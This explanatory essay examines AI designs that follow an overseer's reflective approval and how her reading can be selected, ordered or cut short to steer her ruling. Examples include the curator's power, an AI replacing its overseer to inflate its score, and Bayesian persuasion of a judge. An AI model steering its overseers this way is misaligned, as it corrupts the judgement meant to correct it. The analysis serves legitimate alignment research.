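# Letting an AI's overseer choose what to read: selective exposure and motivated inquiry

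## The proposal that the overseer should pick the arguments

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Some proposals in the field would have an AI act on the *reflective approval* of its *overseer*. The overseer is the person, group or model whose approval determines what the AI should do, and reflective approval is the approval the overseer would give after time, information and argument, as opposed to an immediate reaction. Someone must therefore decide which facts and arguments the overseer sees. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, two writers who worked on these proposals, both gave much the same answer, which is that the overseer should decide.

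Suppose an AI works for a state's security service. Its overseer must rule on whether it may assist with a harsh method of interrogation, and she leans towards permitting it. That leaning is her *prior verdict*, the view she holds before she begins to reflect. She has three months, a large library, and an AI assistant that finds and summarises material for her. At the end she rules, and the AI follows her ruling.

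### Why anyone would wait for her second thoughts

Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, a site that explained alignment ideas, contains the plainest version of the idea. Before each move, an AI agent called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give every available action "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano offered this as an alternative to goal-directed AI, which pursues an objective of its own. He warned that if capable machines pursue their own goals, those goals may shape the future as much as ours do.

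Most of the difficulty comes from the words "at length", which specify how long Hugh, the overseer, spends but not what he reads. If he were questioned today, he might answer from the morning's news, and an AI that acted on his answer would inherit whatever the news left out. Three months of reading should produce a better answer, but he could spend that time reading almost anything.

Some people doubt that the view reached after longer reflection is the safer one. When Dai posted "Three AI Safety Related Ideas" on the forum LessWrong on 13 December 2018, one commenter replied that reflection is dangerous and that instinct keeps it in check. The commenter argued that people reason their way to grand theories that call for killing a whole class of their neighbours, and that gut feeling is what makes people object. Dai answered that instincts formed on a narrow range of situations and are a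 poor guide outside it. For example, a player might find that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient, and have to decide whether it is permissible to shut the game down. Leaving it running is not clearly the safe choice, since that could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai granted that reflection often goes wrong, but thought the only remedy was to learn to do it better.

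### How a reading list can decide a ruling

If an overseer stops reading once she feels sure, the choice of what she reads first can decide her verdict, even when every argument is honest. Suppose, in an invented example, that her leaning starts at +1, where positive numbers favour permitting the practice. The library holds two arguments for permitting it, each worth +1 to her, and two for forbidding it, each worth −2. If she reads all four, in any order, she ends at −1 and forbids the practice. Now suppose she feels sure, and stops, at +3 or −3. If she reads the favourable arguments first, she goes from +1 to +2 to +3, stops, and permits it. If she reads the unfavourable ones first, she goes from +1 to −1 to −3, stops, and forbids it.

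Order can matter even if the reader doesn't stop early. An early argument can change how much weight she gives later ones. For example, after a vivid case about a bomb plot, worries about abuse may seem fussy. Each item also affects what she looks up next. If she read everything and gave each item the same weight whenever it came, order wouldn't matter, but omissions could still mislead her.

A *curator* is a person or system, such as a search engine or an AI assistant, that selects, orders or summarises the material the overseer sees. This gives the curator some power over the overseer's verdict. *Steering* is moving that verdict by controlling what the overseer sees.

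Rohin Shah, who summarised Dai's post and a companion post in his Alignment Newsletter that month, explained why it is hard to forbid curators to manipulate. An attacker who wants to change someone's values can measure success by whether the target starts to behave accordingly, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and the two can look identical. For example, the overseer clearly should know a doctor's account of what the interrogation method does to a detainee, but a curator who wanted a ban would also put that account at the top. A curator could also manipulate without wanting any particular outcome. The newsletter also covers AI systems that corrupt their users' values by accident, for instance with moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong.

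### Christiano's two designs

Letting the overseer choose the arguments looks like the direct way to get rid of the curator. In a *self-directed inquiry*, the overseer decides what to read, in what order, and when to stop.

The idea grew out of indirect normativity, a term that Christiano credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* defines it as attempting to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The programmer specifies a process for finding out what is good instead of listing good things. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, another of Christiano's essays, expresses this as a formula. Let U(w), the utility of a possible world w, be how good he would judge w to be "after an idealized process of reflection". A powerful AI should then take the action a that maximises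 the expected value of U(w), given that the AI does a.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define the process exactly. Roughly, the design simulates a human brain in a quiet setting and gives it an enormously powerful computer to think with. U is whatever utility function the simulated person comes up with. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100. The definition is easy to state and nobody can compute the answer exactly, but the hope is that an AI can approximate it. The essay disputes both the feasibility of the design and its background assumptions. Christiano himself did not think the design adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible".

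The simulated person in the 2012 design follows whatever lines of thought she likes, and no one selects material for her. The AI takes no part in her thinking and only tries to work out what she would conclude.

Christiano later proposed that the reflection happen in the real world. The AI would keep people safe, let them "deliberate(/mature) however they want", preserve as many options as it could in the meantime, and do what they asked once they had worked out what they wanted. After a very long time, and with access to all of the AI's inputs and outputs, those people would score its conduct from −1 to 1, where 0 means that nothing morally relevant happened. He expected this to be safer and easier to build than a hypothetical process. He acknowledged the drawback that the AI would no longer be isolated from the people deliberating, since it would protect them and supply what they need to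 think with. In the running example, the assistant that fetches the overseer's reading may be the system whose conduct she will judge.

His starting proposal for a safeguard was a running check on the people themselves. Every hour or so, someone asks the overseer to look at the person she has become and to say what fraction of her value that change destroyed. Call the losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, and let V be the final score, which for this purpose runs from 0 (a barren universe) to 1 (the best possible use of it). The AI's utility is the product

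V × (1 − ℓ₁) × (1 − ℓ₂) × …

Multiplying the hourly factors can give a very different result from averaging them. Three months contain about 2,160 hours. If each hour reduces the value by a thousandth of one per cent, about 98 per cent of it survives. If the AI kills the overseer in one of those hours and replaces her with a robot accomplice, that hour's factor is zero and so is the product, however high the accomplice's final score. An average would have dropped by less than a twentieth of one per cent.

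The check seems well suited to catching violence but much less suited to catching narrow reading. After an hour with articles she agrees with, the overseer would most likely find nothing missing in the person she had become. She would also do each later check, after another hour of the same kind of reading. Christiano foresaw many problems with the arithmetic, and he made the whole scheme depend on the further condition that whoever does the hourly check must understand whatever the AI understands about the situation. An overseer who met that condition would know what her assistant had left out.

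### The exchange of December 2018

Dai's post starts from the worry that people who gain great power, or who can suddenly think much faster, may do things the rest of us would consider bad. He suggested, among other things, that an AI should learn its goals from idealised humans, who live in safe and familiar surroundings with their basic needs met, and should disregard real people's values where these have become corrupt.

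Shah objected, first in the comments and then in the Alignment Newsletter. He wrote that in many circumstances he would trust real people "with skin in the game" over idealised people who reason about those circumstances from afar. He quoted an account of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, accepted an offer to be waterboarded to see whether he would change his mind, and quickly did change it. The account raises the question of what he could have learned, since he must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant.

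Christiano, whose essay *Corrigibility* (2017) Dai quotes later in the thread, replied that the objection fails against the better forms of idealisation. If you think that experiencing X improves your views, "your idealization can opt to experience X". He sees idealisation as a way to give people the experiences "that they believe are best for arriving at correct views", without the limits that technology and competition impose on real people. Dai made the same point in his reply to Shah. He said that idealised people may broaden their experience, even through waterboarding, once they have worked out how to do so safely, and that unlike real people they need not face strange new inputs "before they are ready".

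Shah conceded the main point. He wrote that he had thought the purpose of idealisation was to avoid experiences that might corrupt a person's values, but now saw that it was to have such experiences only when ready for them. He withdrew the remark about trusting real people more. He kept one part of the objection, that an idealised person might choose not to undergo waterboarding even though the experience is important for deciding what to do for the real person.

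Christiano's reply, that the overseer can opt for an experience, applies only if she already thinks the experience would improve her views. Hitchens, on the quoted account, had no particular reason to think that waterboarding would improve his, and a reader has no particular reason to think it of an argument whose force she cannot see before reading it. Shah's remaining point applies even to an overseer with perfect foresight, who may know exactly what the experience would teach her and decline because it would hurt. Christiano had noted a related worry of Dai's in the same comment, that idealised people may turn out selfish and look after themselves rather than the people they stand in for.

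The Hitchens story does not settle the matter for either side. Other people suggested the experience to him, and he agreed to it without being required to. This shows that a person can freely choose the thing most likely to overturn his view, but a reader alone in a library may not get such a suggestion.

Shah's alternative was to train the people who supervise AI until they no longer have such weaknesses. Christiano replied by distinguishing the people who teach an AI how to reason from the people whose wishes the finished AI serves. Developers can select and train the teachers, but putting trained experts in place of the people the AI serves would change whose wishes count. If the interrogation overseer's approval counts because the AI answers to her, then her approval will reflect her ordinary reading habits.

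Dai was less sure than Christiano what good reflection consists of. Shah asked him whether he wanted idealised people to discover their values through experience or deliberation. Dai said he did not know, but guessed that they should deliberate on that choice too and then do what they thought best. In another discussion, he wrote that a solution probably needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well) that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Self-direction is attractive partly because no such breakthrough has been made. If nobody knows the right procedure, leaving it to the overseer avoids building a wrong one into the machine, but it also leaves the procedure to someone who already leans one way.

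### Four powers under one name

"Choosing what to read" bundles together four powers, and different people can hold them.

The framing of a question affects what the overseer reads, and so does the wording of a search. "Has this method ever prevented an attack?" and "Would I accept it for a suspect who turned out to be innocent?" lead her to different arguments. A *directionally narrow query* is a search term that presumes one answer, such as "caffeine health risks"; hers might be "interrogation success stories". Self-direction as defined above need not include the power to frame the question, since someone else may well have written the one she has to rule on.

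Whoever picks the sources may practice *selective exposure*, which means choosing material because it agrees with what they already believe. Researchers also call the measured preference *congeniality bias*, and its size is an empirical question. *Information avoidance* means declining free and relevant information because of what it might reveal or require them to do. For example, an overseer might leave a doctor's report unopened because she would have to act on it if she read it. Philosophers disagree about whether refusing information in this way is always a mistake.

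"Only when ready" is about the power to set the order of reading. Christiano and Dai wanted to spare people strange inputs that arrive too early. That requires giving the overseer control over when she sees an input, but not the right to leave it out. A procedure could let her read the doctor's report in the first week or the twelfth and still require her to read it before she rules. Shah's waterboarding objection does not apply to required reading of this kind, though a rule that forced people to undergo painful experiences would be different.

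Finally, somebody decides when to stop reading. In the calculation above, the power to stop and the order of the pile were together enough to reverse the ruling. The power to stop also removes the difference between delaying the report and refusing it, because an overseer who can stop whenever she likes can keep answering "not yet" until she rules.

*Motivated inquiry* is inquiry in which the answer the inquirer wants shapes the questions, the sources or the stopping point. *Confirmation bias* is broader. It is the tendency to seek, interpret and weigh evidence in favour of a view already held. The overseer weighs the evidence herself whoever chose it, so taking the choice away from her would remove only some of the bias.

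### Two questions and how to measure the answers

Letting the overseer choose her own reading raises two questions. One is whether it frees her from steering by whoever would otherwise select the material. The other is whether it fixes her prior verdict more firmly than other reading would. Self-directed reading can avoid one of these problems and still have the other. An overseer who reads only old favourites from her own shelves is hard for anyone to steer, but she may never change her mind. If she types neutral questions into a biased search engine, she may change it readily, in the direction of the engine's bias.

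Steering is simpler to measure. Researchers could give similar overseers the same question and the same freedom to search, vary the curator's goal, and compare the rulings. If the rulings differ as much as they do when the curator assigns the reading, letting overseers choose what to read has not protected them from steering.

*Entrenchment* means that an overseer's final verdict depends more on their prior verdict than it would after broad reading chosen without regard to that prior verdict. An experiment could measure it with 200 overseers who lean towards permitting the practice and 200 who lean towards forbidding it. A random half of each group would choose their own reading, and the other half would receive a broad selection. In an invented example, after the broad selection, 60 of the 100 who leaned towards permitting the practice permit it, as do 40 of the 100 who leaned towards forbidding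 it, a gap of 20 points. Among those who chose their own reading, 80 and 25 permit it, a gap of 55 points. Entrenchment is the difference between the two gaps, 35 points. If verdicts lie on a scale, the same comparison uses the slope of final verdict on prior verdict in each condition.

By this definition, an overseer who keeps her view is not necessarily entrenched. If 90 of those who leaned towards permitting and 85 of those who leaned against it end up permitting, the starting point hardly mattered, and the arguments or the curator led nearly everyone to the same ruling. One person's ruling also cannot reveal entrenchment, because nobody can see how she would have ruled if she had read something else. The comparison is easier when the overseer is an AI model, because researchers can run the model many times from the same starting point.

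The comparison group is awkward because a curator has to assemble its broad selection. If items are drawn at random from a fixed pool, neither the overseer's leaning nor the curator determines which of those items the overseer gets, but the curator still decided what went into the pool.

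## Whether refusing to read an argument is a mistake

If an experiment found that overseers who choose their own reading stay closer to their first views than overseers who receive a broad selection, that would not settle whether the first group had done anything wrong. Some arguments may be better left unread, as some philosophers argue.

### A novel that would change your mind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a hard case in an essay on the idea that your values are whatever an idealised version of you would value. A novel regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, but you learn that the novel would convert you too. It contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. Should your idealised self read it?

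If you read a novel that you know would change how you want to live, you would think afterwards that you had found a better way to live. Beforehand, you would call the same change brainwashing. You can predict the change accurately and still not know whether to count it as learning. Christiano replied in 2018 that an idealised person can opt for any experience she believes would improve her views. That doesn't settle the question either, because you don't believe the novel would improve your views, though you know you would believe it afterwards.

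Carlsmith is examining a view he calls idealising subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would have a certain attitude to it, such as a desire or a judgement, after some process of idealisation. The word "because" is essential, since it means that her idealised attitude is what makes the thing valuable. If the idealised person instead detected values that exist anyway, we could ask whether the novel makes her better or worse at detecting them, but on this view there is nothing for her to detect. When an orator convinces you that two plus two is five, you are wrong by the standard of arithmetic, but there is no comparable standard for judging the novel's effect on her.

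One substitute Carlsmith considers is to ask whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If a pattern of pixels could make you believe anything, you should distrust it. But the novel passes this test, since it converts people through its particular content. The test also casts doubt on attachments that most people are glad to have, such as love for a home town, since you would have loved a different town if you had grown up there.

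Another substitute is to require full information, so that the idealised self reads everything, including the novel. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on the person's own attitudes, but he has several worries about it. One is that people who read the same books in a different order may end up with very different values. He also wonders whether it is right to force full information on the idealised version of someone who, given the chance, would have deliberately closed off inquiry.

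### Who sets the procedure

If the facts don't determine a single correct procedure, the person's attitudes must. These could be her current attitudes or the ones she would have after idealisation, and Carlsmith finds problems with both options.

If the altruist's present attitudes decide whether refusing to read is a mistake, she is right to leave the novel alone. This is the purest form of self-directed inquiry, but it also vindicates a person who favours a process that locks in his beliefs early and keeps him ignorant forever. On this view, nobody can say he chose badly, because all his other attitudes are judged by his preferences about reflection, which are not judged by anything else. Yet people do revise such preferences. If your favoured method of reflection implied that you should give up something you cherish, you might decide that the method was at fault. Many people are also torn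 about how to reflect, and telling them to use the best method doesn't help. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on the matter by the best rule.

Now suppose her idealised attitudes determine which procedure is right. The right procedure is then the one she would choose after going through the right procedure, which is circular. We could avoid the circularity by accepting any procedure that people endorse once they have been through it, but nearly every procedure would qualify. The altruist is glad of his choice whether he reads the novel or refuses to. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into wanting only paperclips could probably also make you remember the brainwashing as enlightenment. More checking doesn't obviously help. Ten copies of you might spend a thousand years approving each step, but it's unclear why that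 would be enough, rather than a hundred copies or a billion years.

He concludes that your hypothetical selves are advisers, and that you have to choose how far to defer to them. Reflection can still be useful, because different procedures might converge, and even if they don't, nearly all the people you could become may agree that certain things would be mistakes, such as devoting your resources to eating bricks. A person can work with that attitude, but it is harder for the designers of an AI that acts on reflective approval. They must specify in advance which version of the overseer the AI will obey, and her endorsement, before or after, doesn't show that they specified the right one.

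### Guarding some convictions

Lukas Gloor discusses Carlsmith's conclusion in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in a series defending moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of who is speaking. He divides any reflection procedure into a *reflection environment*, which is the set of options open to the person, and a *reflection strategy*, which is how she uses them.

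Gloor's favourite environment is a comfortable retreat, perhaps a lakeside mansion, with a superintelligent AI adviser that is as neutral about values as possible. The person can run experiments on simulated copies of herself, for example to find out what she would value if she had read the philosopher Peter Singer after the LessWrong blog instead of before it. She decides what to ask, which experiments to run and when to finish. Gloor contrasts this with a highly structured environment, in which the AI writes a tree of yes-or-no questions and the answers sort people into types of values, as in a personality quiz. He wouldn't want to use this environment himself, because it gives the person too little control over the outcome. He grants that designers could make it reliably avoid fanatical or unintended results, which is an advantage over the mansion.

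Reflection strategies run from conservative to open-minded. A conservative reflector has *convictions*, Gloor's term for opinions she protects against drift. At the extreme, she has made up her mind and gains nothing from further reflection. An open-minded reflector tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, but at some point she has to give an answer, and her strategy must grow more conservative as that point approaches. If there were moral truths to find, the right time to become more conservative would be when she knew enough to see them. Gloor thinks there probably aren't, so he sees no single right time.

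Gloor gives two reasons why waiting to form moral convictions isn't automatically better. The first is that setting up an open-minded reflection already takes many judgement calls. A person must decide what to learn first, and whether to reflect alone, and risk loneliness, or in company, and risk picking up the values of people she is fond of. Gloor asks why, if she is competent to decide these things before she has reflected, she isn't also competent to form some moral convictions. The second reason is that reflection is dangerous. An adviser that searches for persuasive arguments may find some that work by exploiting quirks of the human mind. He imagines a sweet so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and would experience this as being won over to a morality of sweets. He thinks someone who distrusts her ability to resist such influences, and whose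 present views matter a great deal to her, has a good reason to form some convictions early.

One commenter on the post objected that he couldn't see how to form a conviction even if he wanted to, because a persuasive argument might change his mind tomorrow. The only way he could think of to prevent that was to block the argument or the change of mind, which he called "a dangerous hack" that could damage his whole belief system. Gloor replied that by "conviction" he meant something much weaker, little more than whatever makes a person very confident that she won't change her mind. He thought it was fine if she occasionally did, but she guards against changing it by a route she wouldn't endorse. He wouldn't much mind if friends pressured him into liking beetroot, but he would mind if they pressured him into changing his moral views.

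The reply makes convictions look harmless, but it doesn't cover the case of the novel. The altruist knows he would lose his view if he read it, so he can protect his altruism only by not reading it. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether he should endorse being converted by a novel, a question Carlsmith couldn't answer.

Gloor's other good reason for forming convictions early is more useful for the overseer in the interrogation case. He says that some people can't help forming them, and that this is fine if they have a solid grasp of the alternatives. For example, they might be able to pass an ideological Turing test, which means stating a rival view so well that its supporters would take them for one of their own. An overseer who leans towards permitting harsh interrogation would have to be able to argue for a ban as its advocates do. She probably couldn't do that without having read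 them, so on this account she would need to read their arguments before she could justifiably stop.

### People who would rather not find out

Both philosophers write mostly about people who want to reflect well. June Ku proposes an AI that works out what a person ought to value from the standards that person implicitly appeals to when reflecting. In the comments on a talk by Ku, a questioner asked what the AI would do about people who don't want to reflect well. The questioner suggested that many people are caught up in status games that make them want to keep their moral views from changing.

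Ku answered that the AI would ignore the wish to freeze unless the person's own deeper standards supported it, because it would follow only correct reasoning from those standards. She thought the problem was worse for Christiano's 2012 design, which simulates the whole person, biases included. Her answer deals with the frozen overseer by ending self-direction. The AI now uses a theory of correct reasoning to decide which of the overseer's thoughts count, and if the theory is wrong, the overseer cannot object. Ku had some sympathy with the worry that such a design would be brittle, and said that she would want further checks on it.

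In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how many people would be unwilling to act on the conclusions of open-ended moral reflection. They expect superintelligent advisers to clear up many factual disputes and errors of reasoning, but not to bring people to the same moral view or make them want to act on such conclusions. Some people would accept only constrained reflection, which can't depart from a starting belief such as a religion or environmentalism. Politicians already do this when they pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is mistaken. Others wouldn't want to act on moral reflection at all. You may suspect that after countless years of thought you could no longer justify buying your partner a birthday present when strangers need the money more, yet you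 might still want to buy it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that it would help much if the reflective self could explain its reasons. An argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought, with a better mind, may not persuade you today. They compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. They add that if there are moral truths and believing them is motivating, people may avoid learning them for that reason, much as some of us avoid lectures on how much we should give to charity. They guess that most people today would dismiss the idea of such reflection, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find their idealised selves alien and unappealing. They offer no survey to support this, but it is plausible, and it gives some reason to doubt Christiano's hope that people will use their freedom to seek out whatever would correct them.

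Their arguments for disagreement and for unwillingness have different implications for entrenchment. They compare moral reflection to a partly random walk. People who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be far apart. These walkers disagree, but they aren't entrenched like the politician with like-minded advisers, because where they finish depends on the route and hardly at all on the starting point.

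### The case for ignoring evidence about facts

The overseer's ruling on interrogation also depends on facts. Whether the method has prevented attacks doesn't depend on her opinion. The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument for refusing to read even when the question is factual. He presented it in a lecture in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published the first discussion of it a year later. Kaave Lajevardi sets out Kripke's own steps in *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016). Let p be the statement that the method has prevented attacks, and suppose the overseer knows p. The argument then runs roughly as follows.

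1. If p is true, any evidence against p is misleading, in the sense that it leads to a false conclusion.
2. She knows p and can see that step 1 holds, so she knows that any evidence against p is misleading.
3. If she accepted such evidence, she would lose a true belief or gain a false one, and she wants above all to avoid that.
4. Anyone who knows that a kind of action leads to what she most wants to avoid should resolve now not to take it.
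5. She should therefore resolve now not to let any evidence against p influence her.

In a 2013 review of Kripke's collected papers, *Philosophical Troubles*, Stephen Yablo likens the resolution to tying oneself to the mast. People do reason this way. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), Thomas Kelly repeats a story from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend explained that Peirce was not an economist and might be fooled by false arguments. Peirce already accepted that free trade was the true doctrine, the friend said, and surely didn't want to believe something false.

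Harman's reply, as Kelly summarises it, is that seeing evidence can change what the overseer is justified in believing. Before she sees any evidence against p, she is justified in believing p, and so in believing that such evidence would be misleading. Once she has seen some, she may no longer be justified in believing p, and then she has no grounds for calling it misleading. Her earlier belief therefore never entitles her to dismiss evidence she has already seen.

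This is convincing for an overseer who has read the report, but less so for one who hasn't opened it, since for her the later moment never comes. Kripke made a similar point in response to Harman, stressing that his own argument concerned a resolution made in advance. He also allowed that the dogmatic strategy is sometimes rational. Lajevardi goes further and accepts the conclusion. He argues that it isn't irrational to ignore all the evidence against something you know if you want above all to avoid losing true beliefs or gaining false ones.

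Lajevardi distinguishes what a person should do given the facts from what she should do given what she can tell. In the first sense, a dying woman should drink the cup of panacea in front of her even if she has no idea what is in it. In the same sense, an overseer who knows p should ignore the evidence against it, and Lajevardi adds that if she also knows that she knows p, she should ignore it in the second sense too. But an overseer who is wrong about p may feel just as sure. The philosopher Michael Veber objects that, in practice, people often think they know things they don't, so anyone who adopts this rule will discard some evidence that isn't misleading. If two overseers are certain of opposite answers and both follow the rule, one of them is protecting a mistake. The theorem that free information never hurts an ideally rational agent also counts against the rule.

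Kelly has a further objection, which recalls the reading list that could reverse a ruling. It concerns someone who has no opinion on a question but will dismiss any evidence against the first opinion she forms. If two equally reliable experts disagree about the question, she will believe whichever she consults first, even if she chose that one because his office was nearer. Kelly thinks it very implausible that what she is justified in believing depends on whom she consults first. He assumes that the order in which evidence arrives makes no difference to what it is reasonable to believe.

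None of this means an overseer must read everything. The essay *A principled conservative impulse* grants that people with limited time may reasonably set aside some moral challenges to focus on more pressing ones, but it warns against dismissing a well-supported view just because it sounds weird. An overseer with three months can't finish a large library, and that justifies skipping most of it without appeal to a paradox. But lack of time is a reason to skip long or repetitive items on both sides, so it doesn't explain her choices if everything she skips would have counted against her view.

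### Reading everything and checking only half

Kelly doubts that real people resemble Kripke's dogmatist. He starts from experiments in which people with opposite views on whether the death penalty deters murder looked at the same mixed set of studies, and typically moved further apart. If anything, they paid more attention to the unwelcome studies than to the welcome ones, and people who look more closely for flaws are more likely to find them. People are also better at spotting a fallacy when they disbelieve the conclusion.

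Uneven scrutiny can favour an overseer's view even when she rejects only flawed arguments, as an invented example shows. A library holds ten arguments on each side of a question, and five on each side contain a flaw. The overseer spots 80 per cent of the flaws in arguments she dislikes and 20 per cent of those in arguments she likes. After reading all twenty, she has rejected four arguments against her view and one for it, which leaves six against and nine for. A second overseer who leans the other way reads the same twenty and ends up with nine to six in the opposite direction.

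The habit is hard to condemn because someone who finds a real flaw in an argument has a good reason to reject it, whatever made her look. Kelly concludes that if justification depends only on the evidence a person has, polarisation of this kind needn't make her belief unjustified. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) describes him as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is a rational practice. In the example, though, the overseer's nine-to-six count is a poor guide to the arguments in the library, and she could know this if she knew how unevenly she had checked them. The arguments she checked less closely deserve less trust than those that survived her closer scrutiny. If the two overseers compared notes, they would find that together they had caught at least eight of the ten flaws, leaving neither side with more than six arguments.

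Both overseers read the whole library, so a broader reading list would have changed nothing. Readers who are given a broad selection also check unevenly, so comparing entrenchment with theirs removes much of the effect. The remainder is closer to the part caused by choosing one's own reading.

### Error when there is a right answer, and when there isn't

We can count mistakes when a question has an answer that doesn't depend on the overseer. Suppose that permitting the practice in the earlier invented experiment is the wrong answer. Self-chosen reading raises the error rate from 60 to 80 per cent among those who leaned towards permitting it, and lowers it from 40 to 25 per cent among those who leaned against. Over all 200 overseers, mistakes rise only from 100 to 105. If permitting is the right answer, mistakes fall from 100 to 95.

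In this example, entrenchment changes which people are wrong but hardly changes how many. It does more harm the more often people's first leanings are mistaken, and it would help if most of those leanings were sound. An AI that answers to one overseer doesn't benefit from the average across people, because the outcome depends entirely on which side she happened to start on.

We can't count an overseer's mistakes on a question that has no independent answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that if each person's values depend on how she would like to reflect, then she gets to decide how far reflection may move her from her starting views. An overseer who stays close to her prior verdict may simply have chosen not to let reflection move her far. We could instead ask whether she later endorses the way she reflected, but Carlsmith's point about brainwashing shows that her endorsement proves little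 by itself.

Gloor suggests a more demanding test in a related context. He doesn't mind if a person's values are under-defined, so that different runs of her reflection would give different results, as long as she understands and accepts this. He sees a problem if she would change how she reflects once she noticed her assumptions. The same test could apply to entrenchment. Before the overseer rules, someone could tell her that, among people who began with her views, 80 in 100 permitted the practice after choosing their own reading, compared with 60 in 100 after reading a broad selection. If she then asks for the broad selection, her earlier reading fell short by her own standards, whether or not there are moral standards independent of hers. If she hears the figures and keeps to her own list, she has made no mistake by this test, and neither would the altruist who won't open the novel.

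## Mathematical models of choosing one's own evidence

On a factual question, we can hold an overseer's reading to a stricter standard than whether she endorses it afterwards. Probability theory determines how confident she should be after seeing any given item, so we can use it to work out when choosing her own material distorts her beliefs. It is much less useful for questions that have no answer independent of her.

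Let H be the claim that the harsh interrogation method has prevented attacks. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds on H = old odds on H × (chance of seeing this evidence if H is true ÷ chance of seeing it if H is false)

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the overseer is 70 per cent confident of H, her odds are 7 to 3. If she then finds a report that she was twice as likely to find if H is true as if it is false, her odds become 14 to 3, and her confidence rises to 82 per cent. Evidence that she was equally likely to see either way doesn't change her confidence.

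### Free evidence and the perfect reasoner

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if the evidence might change the decision for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose that permitting the method is right if H is true and wrong if it is false, and that the overseer cares only about ruling correctly. At 70 per cent confidence in H, she permits the method and expects to be right in 70 cases out of 100. She is then offered a free audit of the interrogation records that gives the true answer 80 per cent of the time. In 100 such cases, H is true in 70, and the audit supports it in 56 of those and in 6 of the other 30. After a favourable audit she is 90 per cent confident and permits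 the method, which is right in 56 cases. After an unfavourable one she is 37 per cent confident and forbids it, which is right in 24. The audit therefore raises her expected score from 70 to 80. If the audit were right only 60 per cent of the time, even an unfavourable result would leave her about 61 per cent confident. She would permit the method either way, so reading the audit would not change her expected score.

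The proof generalises this. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, she can still do what she would have done without it, so the best act given the evidence is at least as good by her lights. Write P(e) for the chance of result e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once she knows e. Then

Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

where the sums run over the possible results and each maximum is over the acts open to her. The left side is the value of reading first, and the right side is the value of deciding now.

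Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the general conclusion "clearly false", and the conclusion does depend on several assumptions. The overseer must maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. Gathering the evidence must have no drawbacks that matter to her, which excludes, for example, learning about waterboarding by undergoing it. Looking at the evidence must not change whether her acts would succeed, as it might if opening a file alerted a suspect. She must also know which result she got, which is a less trivial condition than it looks.

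Where the assumptions hold, Kripke's dogmatist gains nothing by refusing to read. If she is certain of H and updates correctly, no report can change her belief, so reading one neither helps nor harms her. If she is slightly less than certain, she can only expect to gain from reading it.

The audit also illustrates that, for anyone who updates correctly, the expected posterior (the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each is) equals the prior. The audit leaves her at 90 per cent in 62 cases and at 37 per cent in 38, which averages to 70 per cent, where she started. This holds for any audit, because however it sorts the hundred cases, H is still true in 70 of them. Researchers also use this rule to test language models. It means that an overseer can't plan a course of reading that she expects to make her more confident, but both she and a curator can affect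 how her possible credences spread around the average.

### What a prosecutor can do to a perfect judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a curator can achieve under this constraint. In their example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30 per cent likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50 per cent. A prosecutor, who wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty, decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report everything he finds.

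If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. His best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones, which means 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge is then exactly 50 per cent confident that a flagged defendant is guilty, so she convicts all 60. She convicts them even though she knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible.

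He can't do better, because her average confidence must stay at 30 per cent and she needs at least 50 per cent for each conviction. If c is the share of defendants she convicts, then c × 50 can't exceed 30, so c is at most 60 per cent. In general, a judge with prior p and threshold q convicts at most p/q of the time.

The judge is no worse off by her own standard, which counts both kinds of mistake equally. Without the test, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70. Good's theorem still holds, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the investigation. He raises the conviction rate from zero to 60 per cent without lying or exploiting any flaw in her reasoning, so an overseer doesn't have to be gullible to be steered.

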